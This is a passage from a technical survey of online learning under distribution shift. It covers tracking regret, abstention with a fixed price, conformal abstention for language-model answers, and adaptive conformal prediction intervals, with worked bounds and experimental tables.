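| *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* | Fixed in advance | Not relevant | Proportional to length on some interval |
| Marinov and Zimmert | React to the learner | No | At least S√(NT) if the learner is optimal for one switch |
| Auer, Gajane and Ortner | Random, constant distribution in each segment | No | √(LNT) for L distribution changes |
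| Zhang | Fixed in advance | No | √((S + 1)NT) for every S |

The first result concerns single short intervals. In the proof's example, the learner loses at least 62.5 on one block of 250 rounds, while √((S + 1)NT) for two options and two switches is about 2,400, so a learner can fail on that block and still meet the tracking bound. Zhang's tests also run on intervals, but the proof for them requires only that their combined saving be large enough, so individual tests may miss an improvement.

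Marinov and Zimmert's bound depends on an adversary that waits for the learner to explore before changing the losses. The adversary can't do this if the losses are fixed in advance or if the change points are independent of the learner's choices.

Auer, Gajane and Ortner's guarantee also depends on L, the number of changes in the data, instead of S. Qian and Wei point out that a stable problem with S/2 temporary disruptions looks the same as one with about S changes. In such a problem, a regret bound of √(LNT) against the best option in every round implies only the same bound against a fixed option, and this can be well above √(NT). Zhang's bound covers both benchmarks.

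### Games with several decisions

*Tracking the Best Strategy in an Extensive-Form Game* (Pasteris, Savani and Turocy, 2026) extends Exp3.S to games that unfold over several moves, such as poker. After each play, the learner observes only its own loss and the decision points it passed through. The algorithm, TrackEFG, keeps probabilities over the available actions at every decision point. It applies a fixed-share update at the points it visited and leaves the others unchanged. With a single decision point, it reduces to Exp3.S.

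Let H be the largest number of the learner's decisions in one play and A the total number of actions across all decision points. For a parameter ρ, the expected regret against any sequence of strategies with S switches is of order

(1/ρ + ρ(S + 1)) · √(HAT · ln(ρ²T)).

The share rate is 1/(ρ²T). If the learner knows S, it can set ρ = 1/√(S + 1). The share rate is then (S + 1)/T, and the regret is of order √((S + 1)HAT), up to a logarithmic factor. With ρ = 1, the regret grows in proportion to S + 1, as it does for Exp3.S when S is unknown.

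The method avoids treating each complete strategy as a separate option. A game with 20 decision points and two actions at each has up to 2^20, or about a million, strategies, so the √N factor in Exp3.S's bound would be about 1,000. If one play involves at most four decisions, the corresponding factor in this method's bound, √(HA), is about 13.

The guarantee holds only if the opponents' behaviour in every play is fixed in advance, so it does not cover opponents who adjust their strategy to the learner's past moves.

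## What adaptivity costs a predictor that may abstain

A predictor that may decline to answer can avoid some of the errors that follow a change, but each refusal leaves a round without a prediction. The abstention rate is the share of rounds in which it declines, and selective risk is its error rate on the rounds it answers. A predictor can often lower its selective risk by refusing almost everything, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

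### A fixed price for each refusal

Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, combine the two by assigning a loss to each abstention. N experts each predict 0 or 1 and cannot abstain. The learner may predict 0 or 1 and lose 1 if it is wrong, or abstain and lose a fixed amount c, which is less than one half. It sees the correct answer even when it abstains.

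The learner runs exponential weights and adds up the weight behind each answer. It abstains with probability equal to twice the smaller total, and otherwise gives the answer with the larger total. If 70 per cent of the weight is on 1, it abstains with probability 0.6 and answers 1 with probability 0.4. If abstaining incurs a loss of 0.4, the learner's expected loss is 0.24 when the correct answer is 1 and 0.64 when it is 0. A learner that followed an expert drawn at random in proportion to weight would have an expected loss of 0.30 or 0.70, so the option to abstain lowers the expected loss by 0.06 in both cases.

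In general, if a fraction u of the weight is on experts that are wrong, the expected loss is

u − (1 − 2c) · min(u, 1 − u).

The saving is largest when the weight is evenly split, which is also where exponential weights needs most of the allowance of η/8 per round from Hoeffding's inequality. If η is at most 1 − 2c, the saving covers the whole excess in every round. The term ηT/8 then disappears, as it does for log loss, and with η = 1 − 2c the bound becomes

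static regret ≤ ln N / (1 − 2c).

The new bound does not depend on the horizon T. With ten experts and a loss of 0.4 for abstaining, it is 11.5, whereas the ordinary bound is 107 for 10,000 rounds and 1,073 for a million. The new bound helps only when the loss for abstaining is clearly below one half. At 0.49, the new bound is 115, so the ordinary one is slightly better over 10,000 rounds. For some infinite classes of experts, the regret grows with ln T instead of staying constant.

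Neu and Zhivotovskiy's theorem allows η = 2(1 − 2c), which would halve the bound, but its proof uses the inequality (e^η − 1)/η ≤ 1 + η/2, which is false for every positive η. The theorem can fail at that learning rate. For example, if c = 0.25, η = 1, and ten experts take turns being the only one that is right, each expert loses 9 in every ten rounds and the learner loses about 9.08, so its regret grows without limit. The bound with 1 − 2c, which also appears in the paper's introduction, holds. They also prove a lower bound of the same order for c between one quarter and one half, so a better algorithm could improve only the constant.

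### Adding a share step

The abstention rule needs only a set of weights, and Neu and Zhivotovskiy note that these can come from any algorithm. If they come from fixed share, the proof of the tracking bound still works, but without the term ηT/8. With the best share rate, the bound is K/(1 − 2c), where K is the description length of the comparison sequence. The table gives this bound for ten experts and 10,000 rounds.

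| Switches S | No abstention | Price 0.25 | Price 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107 | 4.6 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 272 | 30 | 74 |
| 10 | 722 | 209 | 522 |
| 100 | 1,991 | 1,585 | 3,963 |

The advantage shrinks as changes become more frequent, because this bound grows in proportion to K, while the ordinary bound grows only with the square root of K. If each abstention counts as a loss of 0.4, the ordinary bound is lower when there are more than about 20 switches. Beyond that point the learner can still abstain, but it should use the ordinary learning rate.

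### An illustration of abstentions after a change

These bounds add errors and refusals together, so they do not show how often the learner abstains. The figures below, from the running example, give a rough idea, but they are an illustration, not a published theorem.

Suppose the experts' losses of 0.25 and 0.75 are error probabilities, and the weights follow these averages. Someone tells the predictor about each change, and it then abstains until one expert, the new best one, holds more than half of the weight. The number of abstentions is about S times the recovery time:

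- For S = 10 and the matching share rate of 0.001, the predictor abstains for 29 rounds per change. That makes 290 abstentions, or 2.9 per cent of the 10,000 rounds.
- For S = 100 and a share rate of 0.01, it abstains for 21 rounds per change, or 2,100 in total, which is 21 per cent.

The recovery-time formula gives upper limits of about 370 and 2,760 abstentions. The limit is only about seven times as high with ten times as many changes, because the higher share rate shortens each recovery. With exponential weights, a single change halfway through would cause about 5,000 abstentions.

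In practice, the predictor isn't told when a change happens. If it abstains only when no expert has enough weight, it will keep predicting right after a change, because the old expert still has nearly all the weight. The table compares the two approaches, leaving out the first few rounds.

| Rule | Abstentions, S = 10 | Outdated answers, S = 10 | Abstentions, S = 100 | Outdated answers, S = 100 |
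|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told of each change | 290 | 0 | 2,100 | 0 |
| Abstain unless an expert holds over 50% | 0 | 290 | 200 | 1,900 |
| Abstain unless an expert holds at least 90% | 190 | 190 | 2,500 | 600 |

After a change, the predictor gives outdated answers while the old expert still has enough weight to satisfy the rule. With S = 10 and a threshold of 50 per cent, it never abstains after a change, because the old expert has 52 per cent of the weight after 28 rounds and the new one has 52 per cent a round later. A higher threshold makes the predictor abstain for more of the recovery, but the share rate limits how high the threshold can be. At α = 0.01 the best expert never holds more than about 96 per cent of the weight, so a predictor that required 99 per cent would always abstain.

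No study appears to have varied S while measuring the abstention rate, so the growth in these figures is untested. The closest evidence comes from language models that are allowed to reply "I don't know".

### Confidence thresholds as experts

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) introduces ExAUL, an algorithm that decides whether a language model should answer or abstain. The model drafts an answer, and a scoring function rates confidence in it from 0 to 1, for example by checking whether five other sampled answers agree. The experts are 1,000 thresholds evenly spaced from 0 to 1. In each round, ExAUL draws one threshold at random according to the experts' weights, and the system gives the answer if the score reaches that threshold.

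The user sets a target error rate r and rates each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The loss combines abstention with excess error, and a parameter λ controls the balance between them. The possible losses with λ = √T, T = 30,000 and r = 0.1 are as follows.

| Result of the round | Loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | λ/(1 + λ) | 0.994 |
| Abstention | (1 + λr)/(1 + λ) | 0.105 |

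This amounts to a fixed loss for each abstention, slightly above r times the loss for a wrong answer. Under this loss, answering is better than abstaining whenever the probability of error is below about 10.6 per cent.

If the system abstains, it doesn't learn whether its answer would have been right. When it does answer, one rating gives the loss for many thresholds. If the score is 0.7, for example, every threshold up to 0.7 would have produced the same answer and loss. Lee and colleagues call this feedback unlocking. It reduces the regret from order √(TN ln N), the usual rate for their bandit algorithm, to order √(T ln N), the rate with full feedback. With N = 1,000 thresholds, T = 30,000 rounds and 95 per cent confidence, their bound is about 2,070. Without unlocking, the bound is above 30,000 and so guarantees nothing.

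### From regret to selective risk

Write V for the number of wrong answers minus r times the number of answers. Selective risk is on target when V is zero or less. Multiplied by 1 + λ, the learner's total loss is

abstentions + λ(V + rT).

A threshold of 1 makes the system abstain in every round, because scores are always below 1. Its V is zero, so the same expression gives T + λrT. The learner's regret against the best threshold is at least its regret against this one. Subtracting and rearranging gives

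V ≤ answers/λ + (1 + 1/λ) · regret.

Setting λ = √T and dividing by the number of answers yields

selective risk ≤ r + 1/√T + (1 + 1/√T) · regret / answers.

With the regret bound of 2,070 and r = 0.1, this limits selective risk to 17.5 per cent if the system answers all 30,000 questions and to 24.4 per cent if it answers half. If it answers almost none, the bound is useless, because a few early mistakes can make up a large share of its answers.

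### What sharing would change

ExAUL has no share step, and its regret bound compares it with one fixed threshold. Its guarantee on selective risk still holds through any number of changes, because a threshold that always abstains has V = 0 on all data. But the guarantee applies only to the stream as a whole, so a low error rate on easy questions can offset a high one on hard questions. After a change to easier data, the system may also keep refusing questions it could answer.

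A share step could address both problems. With a regret bound for each segment, the same conversion would limit selective risk within that segment, and the learner could use a different threshold in each one, but the guarantee for the whole stream would be slightly looser. Lee and colleagues do not prove a tracking bound.

Recovery might also be too slow with sharing alone. Suppose that after a change, 30 per cent of questions have scores between the old threshold and a better one, and the model gets 40 per cent of these wrong. Refusing to answer them would lower the loss by about 0.088 per round. With ExAUL's learning rate of 0.015 and a share rate suited to one change in 30,000 rounds, the recovery-time formula predicts that recovery would take about 13,000 rounds. The learner would need a higher learning rate as well as sharing.

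### Selective risk on streams with one and nine changes

Lee and colleagues tested ExAUL on two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and the harder Natural Questions, with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 writing the answers. Their single-shift stream has 15,000 questions from one set followed by 15,000 from the other. Their alternating stream switches sets every 3,000 questions, nine times in all. Both streams draw equally from the two sets, so any fixed threshold has the same expected selective risk and abstention rate on each. A difference in ExAUL's results between the streams would therefore reflect the order of the questions.

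Lee and colleagues report that, with a target of 10 per cent, ExAUL kept selective risk under control on both streams when the streams began with TriviaQA and GPT-5.4 wrote the answers. Without feedback unlocking, selective risk rose sharply after the data changed. ExAUL's average regret also rose in response to changes on both streams. Lee and colleagues plot the abstention rates but don't give the numbers, so the effect of the eight additional changes on abstention is unclear.

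GPT-5.4 gets the highest possible score on 44.5 per cent of the Natural Questions, and 14.8 per cent of those answers are wrong. Since these answers all have the same score, no threshold can separate the wrong ones from the right ones. When the stream starts with these questions and the target is below 14.8 per cent, ExAUL therefore moves towards abstaining on everything, and the few answers it has already given can leave selective risk above the target.

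Lee and colleagues report selective risk on streams of 60,000 questions with unequal mixtures. In the steady streams, every question comes from the same mixture, so there are no change points. In the block streams, all the TriviaQA questions come first, and there is one change point. The target is again 10 per cent.

| Share of Natural Questions | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, steady | 7.0% | 8.7% | 10.5% | 13.8% |
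| GPT-5.4, one change | 7.2% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.1, steady | 8.2% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.1, one change | 8.4% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

The change barely raised selective risk in any column, and lowered it where hard questions dominated. This may be because a block of hard questions lets the learner settle on a stricter threshold for them. The learner may also have refused more questions, but we can't check this because the table doesn't include abstention rates.

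The error rate was about 16 to 21 per cent on Natural Questions and 5 to 7 per cent on TriviaQA. Lee and colleagues attribute the error rates above the target in the right-hand columns to the difficulty of the questions. The highest rate in those columns, 13.8 per cent, is within their guarantee, which at this horizon allows about 15 per cent even if the system answers everything. But a user who asked only questions like those in Natural Questions, the harder set, would have had an error rate well above the target.

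All these figures also depend on ratings from GPT-5.4-nano, which disagreed with human annotators on 8.3 per cent of about 4,300 checked answers. That disagreement rate is nearly as high as the target.

Other tests suggest that adapting does increase refusals. Abstention rose when the questions changed from general knowledge to medicine, while selective risk stayed near the target. In a separate test on individual claims from longer answers, with a target of 30 per cent, ExAUL reduced the error rate from 47.8 to 25.4 per cent but refused 68 per cent of the claims.

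A system can instead use a stricter threshold when it detects a change. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that choose from a list of options. It sets thresholds using labelled data and a statistical test, and a detected change can only make the threshold stricter. Selective risk exceeded a 10 per cent target in 3 to 5 of 27 evaluations on shifted data, compared with 5 to 15 when the same statistical test was applied to the model's highest probability. Most of the benefit came from a better confidence score and the choice of labelled data, and using the detected shift to choose between thresholds changed little.

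### A limit for planted inputs

*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, November 2026) proves how far abstention can reduce mistakes in a setting with injected inputs instead of change points. Clean inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, and an adversary can insert any number of others. One unknown rule from a known class determines the correct label of every input. Mistakes count against the learner in every round, but abstentions count only on clean inputs, and the learner never finds out which inputs were clean.

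The size of the class enters through its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. If the learner doesn't know the clean distribution and the adversary fixes its inputs in advance, then for any exponent a from 0 up to but not including 1, the learner can achieve

- mistakes of order T^a, and
- wrongful abstentions of order d · T^(1−a).

For some classes of dimension d, no learner can improve the order of either its mistakes or its wrongful abstentions (those on clean inputs) without worsening the order of the other. Reducing mistakes tenfold means ten times as many wrongful abstentions, up to the limit of T. For T = 10,000 and d = 4, ignoring constants, 100 mistakes correspond to 400 wrongful abstentions, and 10 mistakes correspond to 4,000. The two counts are equal at √(dT), which is 200 in this example.

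An unfamiliar input is difficult to judge because it might be a rare clean one or a planted one. A learner that knows the clean distribution can calculate how often a clean input would leave the label in doubt. Blanchard and colleagues show that, using this calculation, the learner can keep its mistakes to at most about 128 in this example, with at most two expected wrongful abstentions.

These limits do not carry over to tracking. The correct rule never changes in this model, so a learner has no new best expert to find. A learner also incurs no penalty for abstaining on a planted input, whereas after a change point the system is supposed to handle the unfamiliar inputs.

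### A portfolio controller with a safe action

*Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions*, also from November 2026, combines fixed share with a separate rule for abstaining. The controller chooses among three portfolios, of which one is safe, one follows a stock-market prediction and one does the opposite. It abstains by putting the money in the safe portfolio, which is still fully invested in shares.

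Thirteen copies of fixed share, each with a different share rate, learn probabilities for the three actions. The controller calculates what every action would have earned, so it gets full feedback, but several days late. A gate compares each active portfolio's last 50 results with those of the safe one. If the average difference minus 1.645 standard errors is not positive, the gate moves that portfolio's probability to the safe action. Another limit caps the total amount at risk.

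The gate changes only how the controller invests, not the learner's weights. Sharing can therefore keep some weight on every action, ready for a change, without making the controller invest in actions that lack evidence. But the gate also takes time to recover after a change. Suppose, ignoring noise, that following the prediction had earned a fixed amount more than the safe portfolio, and that the two active portfolios then swapped results. The gate would keep approving the old direction until 20 new results had arrived, reject both directions for the next 11, and then approve the new one.

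The paper adds to its tracking bound the total probability that the safeguards withhold, since each withheld unit could have earned at most one unit of reward. Over 2,162 decisions, this total was 1,131. The other terms add up to about 164 for a benchmark that always stays with the safe action. But the bound counts every refusal as a missed gain, even if the refused investment would have lost money.

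The prediction itself failed its main test. The researchers had developed it on 24 stocks and decided in advance to test it on 82 others by doing the opposite of what it suggested. That strategy grew 0.43 percentage points a year more slowly than an equal investment in all 82 stocks, and the planned test for an improvement gave p = 0.83. Following the prediction also did worse than the equal investment. The researchers ran the complete controller on the same 82 stocks only after seeing this result, so they describe the controller's results as exploratory.

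| Version | Decisions with full abstention | Largest shortfall against the safe portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Complete controller | 62.0% | 0.159% |
| Without the gate | 0% | 0.106% |
| Without the limit on risk | 61.8% | 0.165% |
| Without either | 0% | 0.268% |

The shortfalls are small partly because the controller can use only 20 per cent of the capital. On these data, the risk limit gave more protection alone than with the gate, so the additional abstentions did not reduce the largest loss.

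In simulated markets, the controller abstained less often when the prediction carried a real signal. The prediction was right in one period, useless in another and reversed in a third, all of equal length. The controller abstained in 97.7 per cent of decisions with no real signal, 35.4 per cent with the weakest signal tested and 32.0 per cent with a signal four times as strong, so when there was a signal, most abstention came from the period when the prediction was useless. The simulations varied the strength of the signal but not the number of changes.

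## What adaptivity costs in the width of prediction intervals

Instead of abstaining, a predictor can answer with an interval, such as "between 40 and 60". Coverage is the share of rounds in which the interval contains the true value. At a given coverage, narrower intervals are more efficient.

Conformal prediction turns point forecasts into intervals meant to contain the truth at a rate of 1 − r, where r is the target error rate. The simplest version uses the 1 − r quantile of the absolute errors of past forecasts as the half-width of the next interval. With 99 past errors and r = 0.1, the half-width is the 90th smallest error. If the old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The interval therefore contains the truth with 90 per cent probability. This holds even for poor forecasts,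 but their intervals may be too wide to be useful.

A change point breaks exchangeability. If the errors are normally distributed and their standard deviation doubles, an interval that covered 90 per cent of outcomes before the change will cover only 59 per cent afterwards if its width stays the same.

### Widening after a miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct for such changes by adjusting which quantile the learner uses. In their method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), the half-width in round t is the 1 − a(t) quantile of past errors. The level a(t) starts at r and changes after each round:

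a(t+1) = a(t) + κ · (r − miss(t)),

where miss(t) is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and κ is the step size. With r = 0.1 and κ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the next interval. The two balance when one round in ten is a miss.

If the spread of the errors doubles while the learner still takes its quantiles from the old errors, the level has to fall from 0.1 to about 0.001 to restore coverage. Ignoring noise, the miss rate falls from 41 to 15 per cent in about 100 rounds with κ = 0.005, and in about 10 rounds with κ = 0.05.

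The larger step also makes the width unstable. At κ = 0.05, three misses in a row push the level from 0.1 to below zero, where the interval becomes infinitely wide. At κ = 0.005, this takes 23. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (Principato and Stoltz, 2026) cites a proof, for a slightly simplified setting, that ACI's intervals are wider on average than ordinary conformal intervals even in quiet periods, when the data are exchangeable. The extra width grows linearly with the step size, much as fixed share's excess loss grows with the share rate.

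For data that follow a hidden Markov model, Gibbs and Candès derive a bound on the squared coverage error that is smallest when the step size κ is √(2d), where d is the average change per round in the ideal level. By this formula, their choice of κ = 0.005 suits a shift of 0.1 in the ideal level about once every 8,000 rounds, while κ = 0.05 suits a shift of the same size every 80 rounds.

In tests on stock volatility, ACI kept coverage over two-year windows near 90 per cent for all 12 stocks. A method with a fixed level failed clearly on four of them, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage swung much further from the target when Gibbs and Candès stopped dividing each error by the predicted volatility.

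### Why coverage alone is not enough

ACI's long-run coverage guarantee holds for any data. The level always stays between −κ and 1 + κ, because an infinitely wide interval cannot miss and an empty one always does. The sum of all the updates is therefore bounded. With a starting level of 0.1, the average miss rate over T rounds differs from the target by at most

(0.9 + κ) / (κT).

For T = 10,000, this bound is 1.8 percentage points with a step size of κ = 0.005 and 0.19 with κ = 0.05. A larger step size improves the guarantee but makes the intervals more erratic. As *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022) points out, the guarantee does not limit the length of the intervals, and large steps often produce infinite ones.

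A learner can meet its coverage target without looking at the data. Principato and Stoltz note that it can give the widest possible interval in 90 per cent of rounds and an empty one in the rest. Coverage is then 90 per cent, but none of the intervals is useful.

More subtly, ACI might alternate between intervals that are too wide and too narrow, so that its errors cancel, as the two halves of the running example did in static regret. Measuring coverage over short windows detects long imbalances but not rapid alternation, so the widths need checking too.

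### DtACI: step sizes as experts

The best step size depends on how fast the data change, which the user rarely knows and which may vary over time. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, therefore run several copies of ACI with different step sizes and treat them as experts. In the experiments, their method, dynamically-tuned ACI (DtACI), uses eight step sizes, doubling from 0.001 to 0.128.

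Let b(t) be the level at which the interval would only just have contained the outcome. A copy with level a has the pinball loss

- r · (b(t) − a) if its interval contained the outcome, and
- (1 − r) · (a − b(t)) if it missed.

When r = 0.1, an interval that is too narrow adds nine times as much loss as one that is too wide by the same amount on this scale. ACI's update is a gradient step on this loss.

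With k copies, DtACI applies the usual loss update to their weights, using the pinball loss, and then sets

w(t+1, i) = (1 − α) · v(t, i) + α/k,

where v(t, i) is copy i's weight after the loss update. This is exactly fixed share, with k in place of N. The learner uses the weighted average of the copies' levels for its interval, and each copy adjusts its own level according to whether its own interval would have missed.

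The share step keeps some weight on every step size. Without it, a long quiet period could leave the large steps with almost no weight, and the learner would be slow to return weight to them after an abrupt change. AgACI, the method from *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, also combines copies of ACI but gives old and recent losses similar importance. Gibbs and Candès compared AgACI with DtACI on normal data whose mean alternated between −0.075 and 0.075, then between −1.5 and 1.5, and finally between the small values again. DtACI adjusted its step size both when the large shifts began and when they ended. AgACI was slow to increase its step size when they began and never reduced it afterward, which led to large coverage errors in the last phase.

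On data without changes, DtACI's coverage was slightly less accurate than AgACI's, because DtACI's level kept fluctuating. When the mean drifted smoothly, one step size was adequate throughout, and the two methods performed almost identically.

DtACI's weights still take time to move. For intervals of 500 rounds, the recommended settings are α = 0.001 and η ≈ 2.8, the latter for eight copies and r = 0.1. If a different copy becomes best and its pinball loss is lower by 0.01 per round, the recovery-time formula gives at most about 325 rounds. That gap is fairly large, since the average pinball loss in a stable period is about 0.045. Meanwhile, each copy keeps adjusting its own level, so the intervals can adapt before the weights do.

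Constant α and η can also leave a small permanent error in long-run coverage. Gibbs and Candès prove that the error disappears if both rates fall to zero, but they advise against this unless the pace of change is steady, because falling rates give old data more weight.

### PID-Expert: a loss for width and misses

Pinball loss measures errors in the level, so it accounts for width only indirectly. In *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) include width directly in the loss, using a method called PID-Expert.

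Its experts are proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controllers, a type of feedback rule from engineering. Each controller sets the half-width of an interval by adding three parts:

- The first part rises after a miss and falls after a hit.
- The second corrects for any accumulated excess or shortage of misses.
- The third forecasts the size of the next error.

All the controllers use the same point forecasts and error forecasts. They differ in three settings for how strongly they react to misses, and seven values for each setting give 343 controllers.

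The loss of controller i is

ℓ(t, i) = width(t, i)/B + λ(t) · miss(t, i).

B is the width that would have covered 90 per cent of outcomes in an initial window, so an interval of normal width contributes about 1. The penalty λ starts at zero, rises by 0.018 when the combined interval misses, and otherwise falls by 0.002, but never below zero. λ has to depend on the combined interval because averaging changes which outcomes count as misses. If two equally weighted controllers have half-widths of 1 and 3 and the error is 1.5, the first misses, but the combined half-width of 2 covers the outcome.

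After the usual loss update, a share step spreads a fraction α of the weight equally across all controllers. Liu and colleagues set α = 1/(2L), where L is the number of rounds over which the method should adapt. The combined half-width is then the weighted average of the controllers' half-widths.

The theory treats loss and coverage separately. A fixed-share bound limits the regret against any single controller on any interval, given the penalties that actually occurred. The average miss rate is at most r + λ(T)/(0.02T), a bound that approaches the target r only if λ grows more slowly than T. To prove that λ does, Liu and colleagues assume that a high penalty lowers the probability of a miss below the target. Neither result guarantees narrower intervals at the same coverage.

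### Width in the PID-Expert experiments

The first test used a neural network to forecast a simulated nonlinear series of 2,000 points. With a target coverage of 0.9, all 343 controllers had coverage between 0.901 and 0.909, but the widths of their prediction intervals differed.

| Method | Coverage | Mean width | Lowest coverage over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset controller | 0.904 | 0.360 | 0.860 |
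| PID-Expert | 0.903 | 0.352 | 0.850 |
| Controller with the highest weight | 0.895 | 0.350 | 0.840 |
| Equal average of all controllers | 0.909 | 0.363 | 0.860 |
| DtACI | 0.892 | 0.337 | 0.820 |

The best controller in hindsight, the narrowest with coverage of at least 0.9, had a mean width of 0.348. The largest possible reduction from the preset controller's 0.360 was therefore only about 3 per cent, and PID-Expert achieved two thirds of it. Equal averaging gave wider intervals than the preset controller, so PID-Expert's gain came from its weights. The six methods tested did not include PID-Expert without the share step, so the contribution of sharing is unknown.

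DtACI had narrower intervals than PID-Expert but lower coverage. If the errors are roughly normal, widening DtACI's intervals by 3.3 per cent would match PID-Expert's coverage at a mean width of about 0.348, still slightly narrower than PID-Expert's. DtACI also scored better on a measure that combines width with the size of each miss, but its coverage dropped further in the worst 100 rounds.

The penalty λ was probably small in this test. PID-Expert missed 15 times instead of 10 in its worst 100 rounds, and five extra misses raise λ by only 0.1. At that value, a miss adds as much to the loss as widening the interval by a tenth of its normal width. The controllers therefore seem to provide most of the coverage control, while the weights mainly favour narrow intervals.

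Liu and colleagues also ran 100 simulations each on stationary data, gradual drift and abrupt changes, with 6,000 rounds per run. Coverage was between 0.897 and 0.906 for every method in the next table. The first column of widths gives the calculated width of a symmetric interval that uses the true distribution to cover exactly 90 per cent in every round.

| Data | True distribution known | Preset controller | PID-Expert | DtACI |
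|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 3.29 | 3.41 | 3.34 | 3.30 |
| Gradual drift | not calculated | 5.08 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Two abrupt changes | 4.12 | 4.26 | 4.17 | 4.53 |

On stationary data there is nothing to adapt to, so the extra width directly measures how much adaptivity widens the intervals. It was 3.8 per cent for the preset controller and 1.5 per cent for PID-Expert. DtACI's 0.2 per cent is not comparable because in these simulations it took its quantiles from a fixed standard normal distribution, which was correct for the stationary data and wrong after a shift. This choice helped DtACI in the first row and probably hurt it in the other two.

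Coverage fell temporarily for every method just after the mean jumped. PID-Expert's fell less than DtACI's but somewhat more than the preset controller's. In the worst 500 rounds of each run, coverage averaged 0.873 for PID-Expert, 0.888 for the preset controller and 0.861 for DtACI. Some of this shortfall is ordinary variation, since the worst 500 rounds on stationary data averaged 0.886, 0.892 and 0.878, respectively. PID-Expert's intervals were narrower on average than the preset controller's but missed more often when the data changed.

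The real data were a year of hourly bicycle hires in Washington, DC, and about 100 days of electricity demand from 153 industrial firms in Ordos, China. Liu and colleagues used four forecasting methods on each data set and enlarged the set of controllers to 729. PID-Expert's intervals were 4.8 to 6.6 per cent narrower than the preset controller's for bicycles and 1.7 to 3.3 per cent narrower for electricity, with coverage between 0.896 and 0.901. Their width was within 2 per cent of DtACI's in all eight comparisons.

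The forecasts affected interval width far more than the calibration did. On the bicycle data, PID-Expert's intervals had a mean width of 867 rides per hour with a random-walk forecast and 332 with a neural network.

### Guaranteeing coverage and width together

*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) proves that no method can guarantee both near-target coverage and near-optimal width on every sequence. The optimal width is that of the narrowest fixed interval that reaches the target coverage over the whole sequence.

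Suppose the target is 50 per cent coverage, and all values in the first half lie between 0 and 0.01. In the second half, they either spread out between 0 and 1 or shrink to between 0 and 0.0001. The best fixed interval is at most 0.01 wide if the values spread out and 0.0001 wide if they shrink. A learner that covers the early values will have used intervals far wider than the best fixed one if the values then shrink. If it skips the early values and the later ones spread out, it needs intervals up to 100 times wider than the best fixed one to reach the target.

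With prediction intervals, following whichever expert is currently best can do worse than the best fixed expert, which cannot happen in ordinary prediction with expert advice. This is because a learner that covers 90 per cent of outcomes in every segment may have wider intervals on average than a fixed interval that misses most outcomes in the difficult segments and almost none in the easy ones.

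Srinivas's algorithm allows more misses in exchange for a limit on width. If its intervals may be up to μ times as wide as the best fixed one, with μ above 3, the number of misses is at most of order

(rT + 1) · ln(1/m) / ln μ,

where m is the smallest width that the benchmark may use. For m = 0.001 and μ = 5, that is about 4.3 times the target number, ignoring constants. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better. Srinivas also proves that any method with such a width guarantee on all sequences must exceed the target number of misses by a similar factor, or by a factor of order ln(1/r) if that is smaller, on some data that never change.

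Principato and Stoltz keep the coverage guarantee for all data and let the width guarantee depend on how the data behave. They treat each round's result as a pair, the miss (0 or 1) and the width. Blackwell approachability, a theory of repeated games with several payoffs, gives conditions under which a learner can steer the average of such pairs into a target region. Their algorithm, BO-ACI, forecasts the probability distribution of b(t), the level at which the interval would just cover the outcome. It then chooses the narrowest interval whose miss probability under that forecast is at most r. The forecasts must be calibrated, meaning that they match the observed frequencies in the long run.

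The long-run miss rate is then at most r on any data, and the average width has these limits:

| Data | Limit on average width |
|---|---|
| Exchangeable | Ordinary conformal interval, or the next wider one if r falls exactly on a possible level |
| Very slightly non-exchangeable | Next wider conformal interval |
| One change before the test rounds begin | Narrowest interval valid for the new distribution, under a continuity condition |
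| Chosen by an adversary | Widest possible interval |

This does not contradict Srinivas, because the limit in the last row equals the widest possible interval and so guarantees nothing. The second row requires very small departures from exchangeability. With 99 past errors, the old and new distributions must differ by less than half a percentage point in the probability of any event, except in a vanishing share of rounds. All the limits are asymptotic, so they do not show how quickly the width recovers after a change or how it grows with the number of changes. The theory also assumes that the forecasting model and its past errors stay fixed.

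### Recomputing past errors

After a change, a forecasting model may make large errors until it learns the new pattern. These errors remain in the record and widen later intervals, even though the current model would no longer make them.

Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, recompute the whole record in every round. Their method, RetroAdj, fits the model to about the last 250 observations and calculates the error it would have made on each one if that observation had been left out. For kernel ridge regression and similar methods, this does not require refitting. The error with observation i left out is

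(y(i) − fitted value at i) / (1 − h(i)),

where h(i) measures how strongly observation i influences its own fitted value. For example, an error of 0.6 with h = 0.25 becomes 0.8. With n observations, the work per round is proportional to n² instead of n⁴, or 62,500 instead of 3.9 billion for n = 250.

Jun and Ohn tested the method on simulated data with one abrupt change after round 250 of 1,000 and averaged the results over 50 runs. The target coverage was 0.9, and DtACI set the level in every case shown here.

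| Kernel ridge regression | Linear data: coverage | Linear data: width | Nonlinear data: coverage | Nonlinear data: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old errors kept | 0.952 | 4.163 | 0.935 | 2.643 |
| Errors recomputed | 0.904 | 2.918 | 0.901 | 2.153 |

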